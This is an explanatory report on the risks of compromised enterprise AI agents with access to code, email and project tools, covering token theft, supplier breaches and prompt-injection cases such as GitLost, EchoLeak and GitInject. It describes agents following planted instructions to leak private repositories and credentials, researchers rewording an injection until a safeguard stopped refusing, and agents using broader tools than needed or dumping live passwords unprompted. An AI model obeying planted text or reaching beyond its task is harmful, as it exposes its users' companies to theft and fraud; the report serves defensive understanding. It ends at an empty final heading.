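# What an attacker gains from a compromised enterprise AI agent with access to code, email and project tools

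## Enterprise agents, their access and how control of them is lost

An enterprise agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a company by calling its software tools. Companies use these agents to write and review code, sort and answer email, update project plans and prepare reports. This work requires standing access to the systems that hold the code, email and plans, so anyone who takes control of an agent gains some of that access.

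Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act. *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026), a short report by the threat intelligence vendor Recorded Future, gives the example of a website, for which a chatbot can draft the code, while an agent can also register the domain and set up the hosting. The report cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that up to 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026.

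*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: a language model, the tools it can call, the environment where those tools run, and the authority available there. Goel finds most of the danger in the authority. Companies tend to grant more of it than a task needs, tools pick up further permissions from the machine they run on, and text from outsiders can influence how the model uses that authority. None of this requires a software flaw. An agent is compromised when someone its owner did not authorise controls its actions or access tokens, and that person can do a lot of harm with functions that work as their designers intended.

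### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a project's open issues and email the summary to the team. An issue is an entry in a planning tool, such as a bug, a task or a customer complaint. The agent's software sends the language model the request and a list of available tools. The model cannot access the planning tool directly, so it writes a structured call for the list of open issues. The software passes that call to a connector, the link through which an agent reads from or writes to one service.

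The connector adds an access token to the call. An access token is a digital key that lets software use a service without a password, and OAuth is the common standard for issuing one. Typically an employee or an administrator approved the permissions on a single screen, perhaps months earlier, and the agent has used them ever since. The planning tool checks that the token is valid and covers the call. It cannot check whether the call serves the employee's purpose, because it never receives the employee's request.

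The project tool returns the titles, descriptions and comments of every open issue, whoever wrote them. The software adds this text to the model's input, alongside the employee's request. The model drafts the summary, requests the list of team members, and then calls the mail connector, which uses its own token to send the message.

The task needed one project's open issues, a list of names and the right to send one message. The tokens probably also give the agent access to every project the employee can open, including closed issues, and to years of correspondence if the mail connector can read as well as send. The agent's reach is everything its credentials allow it to read or change, whether or not its task needs it.

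Agents do not reliably use the most limited tool that can do the job. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including a general command line, and a task that only required reading and writing files. The agent used the command line in four of ten runs, with no attacker involved. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, and newer models may behave differently.

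### Whose permissions the agent uses

Under delegated identity, an agent acts with one user's permissions and under that user's name. In the example, the planning tool returns only projects that the employee could open, and the summary goes out from the employee's address. An attacker who takes over such an agent can see what the employee can see, which may be little for a junior designer but is nearly everything for a system administrator. Messages the attacker sends through the agent also carry the employee's name, so colleagues have little reason to doubt them.

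An agent that runs under its own identity has its own account and permissions, often shared by many users. The account has to cover what all of them need, so it tends to have more access than any one of them. Goel describes an agent that helps developers across an organisation and works under the company's credentials. An employee who has no access to a code repository can get its contents by asking the agent. An attacker therefore needs only one employee's login, however junior the employee, to make requests that the agent carries out with the company's credentials.

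Goel favours delegation, through what the paper calls on-behalf-of tokens, because an agent that borrows a user's permissions cannot exceed them. The drawbacks are more tokens to manage, awkward workflows when permissions are too narrow, and an agent that can do less unattended. Delegation also limits what each token can reach but not how many tokens are held in one place, so a supplier that serves five thousand employees this way may well hold five thousand tokens.

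### Four ways to lose control

The simplest way to lose control of an agent's access is through a stolen token. The agent's software must store its tokens, and copies end up in unintended places. Goel gives the example of an automated job that fails and writes keys into its error log. Services commonly accept a valid token from whoever presents it, so a copy works as well as the original until it expires or someone cancels it.

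Many companies rent their agents and connectors from outside firms that hold access tokens for all their customers, so a breach at one supplier can expose even companies whose own defences held. In the breaches at the sales-chat supplier Drift in 2025 and the hosting company Vercel in 2026, attackers reached their targets through a supplier. Recorded Future describes a worse hypothetical scenario, in which criminals take over an assistant platform and use its agents to attack the mail and files of thousands of users at once.

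An attacker can take control of an agent through prompt injection, without a break-in. The attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In the example above, the instructions could be in any issue or comment that the model has to summarise. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to the way language models take their input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text returned by tools all reach the model as one continuous sequence, and the model cannot reliably rank them by origin. Willison, the software developer who coined the term, named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs user input as commands. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but language models do not yet offer an equally firm separation.

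An attacker can also take control of an agent by changing its configuration, which includes its standing instructions, connectors, permissions and the memory it carries between sessions. Such a change can affect every later task and, if the agent is shared, every user. The attacker may be an insider, someone using an administrator's stolen login, or an outsider who started with prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) records two demonstrations that started with prompt injection, against ChatGPT in 2024 and the coding tool Windsurf in 2025. In both, the planted instructions were stored in the product's long-term memory and entered every later session.

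### Stealing the keys and steering the agent

An attacker who steals an agent's token can connect directly to the mailbox or code host with ordinary software and copy whatever the token gives access to. These requests bypass the language model, so it cannot refuse them or ask the user for confirmation. Making the model more resistant to prompt injection therefore does not protect against this kind of theft.

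An attacker who only steers the agent does not hold its credentials and has to work through the model, which may refuse, misunderstand or act differently the second time. The attacker can do only what the agent's tools allow, and Brodt and colleagues likewise tie the severity of an attack to the application's permissions and connections. The attacker also needs a way to get stolen data out. However, steering requires no password and no existing access to the company's network, only a place to put text where the agent will read it. The resulting actions come from the agent's usual account and through its usual connectors.

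Steering an agent can also lead to key theft. In one demonstration listed by Brodt and colleagues, a steered coding assistant gave up credentials. In others, planted text led an agent to run an attacker's program on the agent's machine. Conventional malware then maintained the attacker's access without further use of the language model.

### The three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, prompt injection can lead to stolen data only when the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

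The project summary meets all three conditions. The issues and the mailbox are private, some of the text comes from strangers if customers or contractors can file issues, and the agent can send mail. Nothing about this setup is unusual. A mailbox alone can meet all three conditions, since it contains confidential correspondence, accepts messages from anyone and sends messages to anyone. Willison found the same combination in GitHub's official connector, which could read issues filed by the public, read private code, and publish.

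In June 2025 Willison listed fourteen products in which this weakness had appeared since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, and three more from the preceding few weeks. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The model remains as easy to manipulate as before, but the data can't get out. This is a sensible fix for a single product whose maker controls every such route. It protects much less well when a company assembles its own agent from different suppliers' connectors, because no one vendor can see all the routes. Willison advises people who do this to avoid the combination altogether, which is difficult when an agent's job spans code, email and planning.

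The conditions apply only to data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete files, alter code or close tickets on an attacker's instructions.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

Willison's 2025 statement that there was "a very good chance" a model would obey a planted instruction no longer fits the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, puts its resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions sit in third-party content, at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The figure for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, is 99.99%. OpenAI has also retired its older "Connectors" test because recent models had saturated it.

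GPT-6 Sol, from the same family, did less well against indirect attacks, which matter most for office agents. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI's figures of 7 October, which Cross reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Sol therefore failed against about one indirect attack in 35, compared with about one in 480 for Astra. If both figures come from the same test, the choice between two models of the same generation changes the failure rate almost fourteenfold.

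In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. This claim compares the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones, so it doesn't show how the model compares with OpenAI's.

OpenAI ran these evaluations itself with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and it uses the same approach to train its models to resist attacks. This overlap may make the models look more resistant than they are, although it also means that the attacks were not naive. The score for indirect attacks is an average over queries, so it does not measure how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. It also covers only the model, while a company deploys the model with connectors, filters and approval steps, any of which can raise or lower the rate at which attacks succeed in practice.

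Goel's experiment gives some idea of how much an agent's set-up can affect the rate of unsafe behaviour. The agent was built in an ordinary way, using GPT-5.1 with no defences. When instructions were planted in the files of a code repository, it behaved unsafely in nine out of ten runs. The model is older than OpenAI's, the sample is tiny and the attacks are different, so the two results don't establish a trend.

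Willison wrote of filter products advertised as catching 95% of attacks that 95% is a failing grade in web security, because attackers choose what to send and can look for whatever gets through. Sol's 97% is close to that. Astra's 99.8% is much better protection, but it would still leave failures at a company whose agents read very large amounts of outside text. Recorded Future doubts that anyone can secure agents completely against planted instructions, and compares the task to making employees immune to fraud.

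### What the public record consists of

Brodt and colleagues compiled the fullest list of cases, covering 36 incidents and studies of prompt injection dated between February 2023 and January 2026. Twenty-one date from 2025 or January 2026. Of those, seven involve coding assistants and six involve enterprise tools, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The rest involve browsers, general-purpose agents, agents that operate a computer, and one self-spreading program.

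Data theft is the most common result, occurring in 13 of the 21 cases and in all six against enterprise tools. Most of the other cases end with the attacker's code running on the victim's machine or with a harmful change to software or settings.

Brodt and colleagues also break each attack into as many as seven stages, including first entry, lasting presence, spread and the final act. The three cases from 2023 involved two or three stages. Of the 21 recent ones, 15 involved four or more, 12 left something behind that outlasted the first contact, and eight spread to other applications, users or systems. No case covered more than five stages. The number of stages did rise within the list, but the list is made up of prominent cases, and researchers who want to publish have good reason to show longer chains each year.

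Nearly all of the evidence comes from researchers who build an attack against a real product, show that it works, tell the vendor and publish, often after the flaw is fixed. A demonstration shows that the product allowed the attack at the time, but not whether criminals used the same weakness or how often the attack would work against a company with its own settings and approval rules. The survey counts demonstrations and incidents together, so its totals are not a count of victims.

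Brodt and colleagues single out only one financial loss as real. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent named Freysa to release $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. That person wrote to the agent directly, and the case involved no office, mailbox or planted document, so it provides little evidence about enterprise agents.

In the best-documented thefts by real attackers, Drift and Vercel, the attackers used access that a supplier held. Recorded Future still wrote of "the first agentic data breach" as a future event in March 2026, perhaps because it meant a breach that attackers carry out using the agents themselves. The Drift attackers did not need to steer an agent once they had the tokens. Most of the research is about steering agents, but the publicly confirmed corporate victims so far come from key theft. The significance of the shortage of confirmed steering cases is hard to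 judge, because a planted instruction that worked without being noticed would go unreported.

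## What access to code repositories gives an attacker

A repository stores a program's source code and every past version of it. Most companies keep their repositories on a code host such as GitHub or GitLab. Coding agents work there too, reading bug reports, searching the code, proposing changes and reviewing other people's changes. Companies often want them to work on many repositories at once. In June 2026, GitHub opened Agentic Workflows, its feature for running AI agents on repositories, to public preview. The announcement quoted an executive at the car retailer Carvana who valued the agents for changes that span several repositories (GitHub, 2026).

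An attacker who can read a company's repositories gains secrets, knowledge of weaknesses in the product, a map of internal systems, and the code itself as intellectual property. With write access, the attacker may also be able to alter the software that the company's customers install.

### Secrets in files and past versions

Secrets are what an attacker can use fastest, because a working password needs no analysis. Developers leave them in code by accident or for convenience, for example by writing a database password into a settings file so that a test will run. If they later delete the password from the file, anyone who can read the repository's full history can still find it, and it works until someone replaces it. The Drift thefts of 2025 followed an intrusion into the code host of Drift's owner, Salesloft.

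The security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). Changes developers made with AI tools leaked secrets at twice the rate of other changes. The tools may not be the cause, since the people who use them may also work faster or have less experience. The count leaves out private repositories, where developers have less reason to be careful because they expect only colleagues to read the code.

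Coding agents have created new places where secrets can be exposed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before it runs certain commands, and a developer can tell it not to ask again. It then saves the approved command, including any password in it, to a settings file, which some developers upload with the rest of the project. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets across 1,994 repositories, including database passwords and server login keys. More than 1,100 secrets were in these settings files, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Others were in past versions, shared settings and saved transcripts of conversations with the agent.

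In *The New .env*, the security company Radware reports finding credentials in the files where developers write standing instructions for their coding agents. Most were keys for Google's AI services, but some were passwords for production databases. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a company that checks only its older kinds of documentation would miss it.

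Agents can also expose secrets when no attacker is present. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the PC and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the leaks included production passwords and HR tokens. One incident can't show how often such leaks happen, but it does mean that an attacker with access to an agent's transcripts may not need to steer the agent towards a secret, because the agent may already have copied it there.

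### Knowledge of weaknesses in the product

Source code also helps an attacker find flaws in the product. The clearest precedent is the breach of F5, a US company whose BIG-IP products manage traffic and control access for large organisations. No AI agent was involved, but the intruders took the kind of material that a coding agent can often read, and both the company and the US government had to say publicly how dangerous the loss was.

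F5 discovered an intrusion into its network on 9 August 2025. The intruders, who F5 said worked for a nation state, had long-term access. They took part of the BIG-IP source code and information about vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet disclosed or finished fixing. The files came from the product development environment and the platforms where engineers share knowledge, according to an F5 statement quoted in *F5 Breach* (Underhill, 2025). The public learned of the theft only on 15 October. F5 said the US Department of Justice had determined in September that delaying disclosure was warranted.

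CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an emergency directive on the day of the disclosure. It reasoned that the code could give the intruders "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software", as quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). The intruders could study the code for undiscovered flaws and build attacks that exploit them. A successful attack on a customer's device could expose the credentials stored in it and open a way into the rest of the customer's network. FedRAMP, the government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave its suppliers one week to patch or otherwise protect affected devices. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* put the number of hosts behind internet-facing BIG-IP devices at more than 600,000.

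F5 itself said it knew of no undisclosed critical vulnerabilities and no active exploitation of any undisclosed flaw, according to a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack*. BeyondMachines reported that the company released patches for 44 vulnerabilities, including those whose details were stolen.

The two positions are compatible because CISA described what the intruders could do with the material, while F5 described what it had seen them do by October 2025. Neither shows that anyone used the stolen code to attack a customer. But the directive shows that the US government considered the possibility serious enough to give other organisations only days to act, despite the burden on them.

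A list of unfixed flaws loses its value to an attacker faster than the code does. The list saves the attacker the work of analyzing the code, but each patch makes one entry useless against customers who install it. The code remains useful for finding flaws the company doesn't know about, for as long as the company sells products built on it.

### A map of internal systems

Besides the product's source code, many repositories hold scripts that install software on servers and "infrastructure code", files that define servers, networks and permissions so that software can set them up automatically. An attacker who reads these files learns which systems exist, how they connect and which accounts can change them.

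A leak at CISA shows how much one repository can contain. *We Got a CISA GitHub Leak Taken Down in Under a Day* describes a public repository named "Private-CISA", which GitGuardian found in May 2026. It held 844 megabytes of data, about two-fifths of it in the project's history rather than in the current files. The data included build logs, software deployment instructions, infrastructure definitions and backups of internal documentation.

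An intruder who doesn't know how a company's systems are laid out has to explore the network, which creates unusual traffic that defenders may notice. An attacker with a copy of the repository can learn the layout by reading the files somewhere else, without creating that traffic. Knowing the layout also makes stolen secrets more useful, because a password is of little use to someone who doesn't know which system it opens.

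### Whether stolen code is worth much without its team

Stolen source code may have limited value on its own, because a large program also depends on servers, data, customer support and the undocumented knowledge of the people who maintain it. A rival company that copied the code would have engineers who didn't understand it, miss every later improvement and risk a lawsuit. F5's experience is consistent with this. When it disclosed its breach, the company said its operations had not been materially affected, although it was still assessing the possible effect on its finances.

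This argument is mostly right about intellectual property, since a thief is unlikely to rebuild F5 from part of its code. But some small pieces of code are valuable by themselves, such as a pricing formula or a trading rule, and an extortionist only needs to find an owner who would pay to keep the code private.

The argument is much weaker for the other gains, because none of them requires the thief to run the product as a business. A thief can use a password found in the code without understanding the surrounding program. Someone looking for flaws needs a copy of the product to test, and any customer can get one for software like BIG-IP.

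Stolen private code may help an attacker more than open-source code does. Linux runs much of the internet even though anyone can read its code, so a well-made product doesn't need secret code to be safe. But people who write open-source code know that strangers will read it, and outsiders have had years to report its flaws. Private code has often had neither advantage. Open-source maintainers also commonly keep newly reported vulnerabilities confidential until a fix is ready, and F5 lost this kind of information along with its code.

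### From one public issue to private repositories

An attacker can get all this through an agent only if the agent has access to it. In July 2026 the security company Noma published a demonstration it named GitLost, in which a GitHub agent handling a public issue disclosed the contents of a private repository.

The agent ran in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. When an issue was assigned, it read the title and text and replied with a public comment. The task required access to one repository, but the agent could also read the organisation's others, including private ones. Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague but contained planted instructions. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted it publicly. Anyone able to open an issue in the repository where the agent worked could have done the same.

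*Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that Noma ran the test on its own repositories, so no real company lost anything. The file was a README, the introductory page of a project. GitHub's safeguards refused the instruction at first, and the researchers varied it until a small change in wording worked. The test therefore doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed, but a real attacker could also keep trying.

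The configuration's share of the blame is debatable. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* documentation, the agent's tools can by default read only the current repository and public ones. A company has to supply an extra credential before they can read other private repositories. The setting that limits which repositories the agent may read then defaults to everything that credential can open. Noma's configuration was not the default for new users, but a company that wants its agent to work across projects could easily end up with it.

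GitHub has treated the problem as one of configuration. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that at the time of publication GitHub had not added the warning that Noma proposed for the documentation, and that it did not respond to questions from the news site The Register. Callahan's *GitLost* (2026) reports that GitHub later updated the documentation to describe the risky configuration but issued no security advisory. GitHub advised restricting each token to a single repository, limiting what agents can publish and whose text they act on, and having a person review the output.

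GitHub now advertises six layers of defence for the product. One is a proxy that holds the access tokens so that the agent never sees them. This protects against token theft, but it would not have stopped GitLost on its own, because the agent leaked a file it had permission to read. Filters on incoming text and checks on outgoing comments address the problem more directly, but they have to recognise a bad instruction or a sensitive file. Limiting the token to one repository works without that recognition, because the agent can't read the private file.

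AI tools had already exposed private repository data in 2025. In May, Willison described a demonstration in which an agent using GitHub's official connector read a public issue and then published the names of its user's private repositories. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) reports that in October researchers disclosed a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that exposed private code and secrets. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argues that a private repository was never a real security boundary and worked as one only while every reader was a human employee.

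Posting data in a public comment removes less of it, and is easier to notice, than copying whole repositories with a stolen token. Noma's agent published single files on a page that the organisation's own staff could see. These limits are a serious obstacle to stealing an entire product but hardly matter if the attacker only wants a password, which fits on one line.

### What write access adds

When developers accept a change to source code, a build system typically turns the code into a finished program, tests it and prepares it for release. At many companies, it also publishes the result. Customers install the update because they trust the company that sent it. If an attacker's change enters before the build, it reaches customers under the company's name, through the same channel as legitimate updates. Altered code can therefore harm everyone who installs it, whereas code theft mainly harms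 the code's owner.

Many projects limit what an attacker can do with write access by requiring a person to approve a change before it becomes part of the main version. An agent can therefore often only propose a change, and the attacker needs the reviewer to miss the problem. This is more likely if the company also uses an agent to review changes, or if people have become used to approving an agent's work.

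F5's intruders had access to its development environment, so the company had to check whether they had changed anything. F5 found no evidence that they had modified its source code or build systems, according to its *Lessons we are learning from our security incident*. If they had, F5's latest update might have infected customers who installed it, and CISA could not simply have told everyone to install it.

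Docker describes an attack on Nx, a tool that developers use to build software. The attackers published altered versions of Nx directly to npm, the public library from which many programmers download components. Developers' computers and automated build servers installed them, in some cases without anyone opening a file. The altered code looked for access tokens, server keys, cloud settings and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked whether the computer had an AI coding agent installed and, if so, used the agent to search for secrets. None of these versions went through the project's normal release process. A secret that lets someone publish can therefore be as dangerous as permission to change the code, and an attacker with only read access may find one in a repository.

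### Tests of coding assistants

Companies rarely let outsiders examine their proprietary agents closely. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research ran penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) on two such products, which they report on in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

The first product was an assistant that reads a GitHub issue, finds the code responsible and proposes a fix. The researchers tested a copy in an isolated environment. Seeing its source code saved them time, but they believe a determined attacker could have managed without it. Someone with permission only to view the code and file issues could influence the assistant's proposed fixes. A developer still had to start the assistant on the issue, and the product's makers regarded this as consent to anything the agent then did. That consent meant little because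 the issue could contain instructions that did not appear on the page the developer saw.

The researchers also ran their own programs on the system that hosted the assistant, which gave them access to cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the product. An outsider who could open an issue in one project might therefore have obtained code from several others.

The second product let users build their own agents. A user could run programs on the supplier's system and find certificates and details of internal services. Data also remained between sessions, so one user might have been able to read what another had left.

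Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and the first one ran on open models from 2025. A stronger model might have followed fewer of the planted instructions, but it would not have fixed the poor separation between the agent and the supplier's other systems, which let an attacker who controlled one agent reach other people's code.

### Tests of agents in build pipelines

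Agents that run inside the build system work with less supervision than assistants. They start when someone submits a change, often hold credentials for the repository, and may read text written by strangers. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline by running real GitHub workflows on temporary repositories. It covered eleven attack scenarios across five workflows and ran each scenario five times. On GitHub, the repeated runs always gave the same result.

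Every provider's agent failed at least one high-severity scenario, by exposing credentials or by missing a harmful change in review. The most serious failures occurred because the software around the model treated files in an outsider's unapproved contribution as instructions from the project's owners. The strongest models increasingly resist instructions in the ordinary text of a contribution, but these instructions reached the model with the owners' authority. A company therefore can't assume that GPT-6 Astra's high score against indirect attacks applies here.

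Isbarov and colleagues also compared their results with three simulators that researchers use to test agents. Of 69 attack routes, 14 worked on the real systems and 55 failed. The best simulator missed ten of the 14 that worked, and the other two missed all of them, because the simulators did not reproduce the build system details that determined whether an attack worked. A company that tests its agent only in simulation could easily conclude that the agent is safe.

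The study covers only agents that start without a person's approval. Requiring approval for each run lets a person block these attacks but removes much of the automation. The researchers also changed how Google's workflow starts, which gave outsiders' contributions access to secrets, so the workflow they tested was riskier than the one Google supplies. Such agents are widely used. In September 2026, a search of public GitHub code returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's, but it does not show how many run without approval.

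People outside research laboratories have started trying these attacks. Microsoft (2026) began an investigation after seeing attempts at prompt injection in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. It found that Anthropic's agent for GitHub could expose the key it used to reach Anthropic's service, and potentially other credentials on the same machine. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. The attempts in public repositories show that attackers are interested in these agents, but they are weaker evidence than a confirmed theft would be.

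## What access to email gives an attacker

A company's email records what its employees have agreed on, disputed and asked each other to keep confidential. An attacker can also use it to get into many of their other accounts. An agent that sorts mail, drafts replies or prepares someone for a meeting has to read much of this email, so an attacker who compromises the agent can read it too. Some agents can also send messages, which lets the attacker act in an employee's name.

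### What a mailbox contains

An executive's mailbox might hold the highest price the company would pay to buy a supplier, a lawyer's frank opinion of the company's chances in a lawsuit, and a complaint about a colleague. The supplier's owners would like to know the price, the other side in the lawsuit would like to read the lawyer's opinion, and an extortionist could use any of the three. The price is no longer useful once the deal is signed, but the complaint can embarrass people for years.

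An attacker with access to email can also read invitations and attachments. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists meeting attendees, agendas and notes, earnings reports, salary information and acquisition plans among the things a compromised Microsoft office agent could expose.

Mailboxes also contain secrets, because employees email passwords and keys to colleagues, customers and suppliers when they have no easier way to share them.

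An attacker who can read an employee's email can use password resets to get into systems the agent was never connected to. Many services email a link for resetting a forgotten password and treat whoever opens it as the account's owner. Some also email one-time login codes. A second check that does not go through email, such as a physical security key, blocks much of this. Many companies have employees log in to most work services through one central account, so email resets matter most for services that do not use that login.

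### How stolen email led to source code at Microsoft

The theft of Microsoft's own email, which did not involve an AI agent, shows how much an intruder can gain from stolen messages. In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and attributes to the Russian state guessed the password of an old test account, then used that account's permissions to open corporate mailboxes. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. A week later, it reported that the group had opened a very small percentage of the company's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff (Microsoft, 2024).

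The intruders first looked for what Microsoft knew about their own group, Midnight Blizzard. An attacker who reads a security team's email can learn what the team has noticed and adapt.

In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had accessed its source code. By March, it had found that the group had reached some source code repositories and internal systems, and was using information from the stolen mail to access other systems or try to (Microsoft's second disclosure, 2024). Customers and Microsoft had emailed each other some of the secrets the group was trying to use, so the theft also endangered organisations whose own mail had not been breached. Microsoft had found no evidence of compromise in the systems it hosts for customers.

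The March disclosure does not identify which emails helped the attackers get into the repositories. Midnight Blizzard was also unusually persistent, increasing some parts of its attack, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold in February. A less persistent attacker might gain much less from the same emails.

The intruders had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and US federal agencies. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* required the affected agencies to replace any password, token or key they knew or suspected was compromised. They had until 30 April 2024 to identify the full content of their correspondence with the compromised accounts and assess the effect of the theft. Replacing a password is quick, but an agency first had to work out which passwords it had emailed to Microsoft. Later in 2024, Microsoft confirmed that the intruders had accessed customers' emails, according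 to ITPro's *Microsoft confirms customer emails were accessed during Midnight Blizzard breach*.

### What sending adds

Many companies pay invoices and change bank details based on an email. In a fraud called business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate the account of an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites the Australian Cyber Security Centre as saying that small businesses are frequent targets because they often approve payments and account changes without checking independently.

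Fraudsters without a real account try to look as if they have one. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders impersonated the target company's founders or chief executive and sent invoices for around $88,000, typically to financial controllers. They included invented earlier replies so that the request seemed to belong to an existing conversation.

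An attacker who can send email through a compromised agent can write from a genuine address within a real conversation. If the agent can also read the mailbox, the attacker can see which payment is due and how the two people usually write to each other, which helps make a fraudulent payment request convincing. The recipient's trust also helps with other requests, such as asking an administrator for access to another system. Some mail permissions also allow deletion, so the attacker may be able to delete replies before the mailbox's owner sees them.

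A company can stop most payment fraud of this kind, no matter who sent the request, if it confirms changed bank details by calling a number it already has. Some agents only draft messages and leave a person to send them, which helps only as long as people read the drafts.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, answers employees' questions using the mail, files, internal sites and chats they can open. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, discovered that an outsider could make Copilot disclose this material by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak.

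*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account, describes an attack that anyone could start by sending an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to click on anything, only to keep using Copilot as usual. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, it could follow the instructions and pass internal data to the attacker. Its answer would not mention the email, so the employee had almost no sign that anything was wrong.

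The attack could leak anything in the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far, the messages and documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. What the attacker got therefore depended partly on what the employee asked. The attacker could get merger documents if the employee asked about a merger, but might get nothing of value from a question about the canteen menu.

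*EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), notes that Copilot could not send email itself, so the data left by another route. A company that checked only whether the assistant could send email might have concluded that it was safe. Ravia also writes that Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, used only published material and did not reproduce the attack, so their study does not independently confirm it. Their simplest proposal is to stop an assistant from using mail from unknown outsiders when it answers questions about internal projects. This would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also make the assistant less useful. For example, a salesperson who wants a summary of a negotiation needs it to cover both the customer's messages and the internal notes.

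Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, both rated the attack as easy to carry out remotely, without a login or any action by the user, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Unlike the US database, Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability to alter data.

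Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Gruss considered five months very slow for such a flaw and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June.

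No malicious use of EchoLeak is known. Microsoft said it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. Microsoft ran the service, so it was in a much better position than anyone else to check, but it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked. The lack of customer complaints is weak evidence, since customers would have noticed so little of an attack.

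Ravia presents EchoLeak as a new kind of attack. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products and saw no need for a new term. Willison is right that the underlying weakness was not new, but EchoLeak was a practical advance. Earlier attacks generally needed the user to point the assistant at the malicious content, or could extract only very limited data. With EchoLeak, an outsider could put the content in the user's mailbox and wait for the assistant to read it.

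### SearchLeak is a separate flaw

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is easy to confuse with SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) because Microsoft's entries for both have the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Microsoft published the SearchLeak entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June 2026. The security company Varonis discovered SearchLeak, which required the victim to click a link.

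One click on a link could let an attacker extract emails, calendar details and files, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The link led to a real Microsoft address, so filters were unlikely to catch it. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but gave it a severity score of only 6.5, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5, the same as EchoLeak. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

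*Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (OECD, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw found by Varonis, which again exposed data through a link. Three such flaws in one vendor's assistant in little over a year suggest that fixing one way data can leak does not stop researchers from finding another.

### Whether one email is still enough

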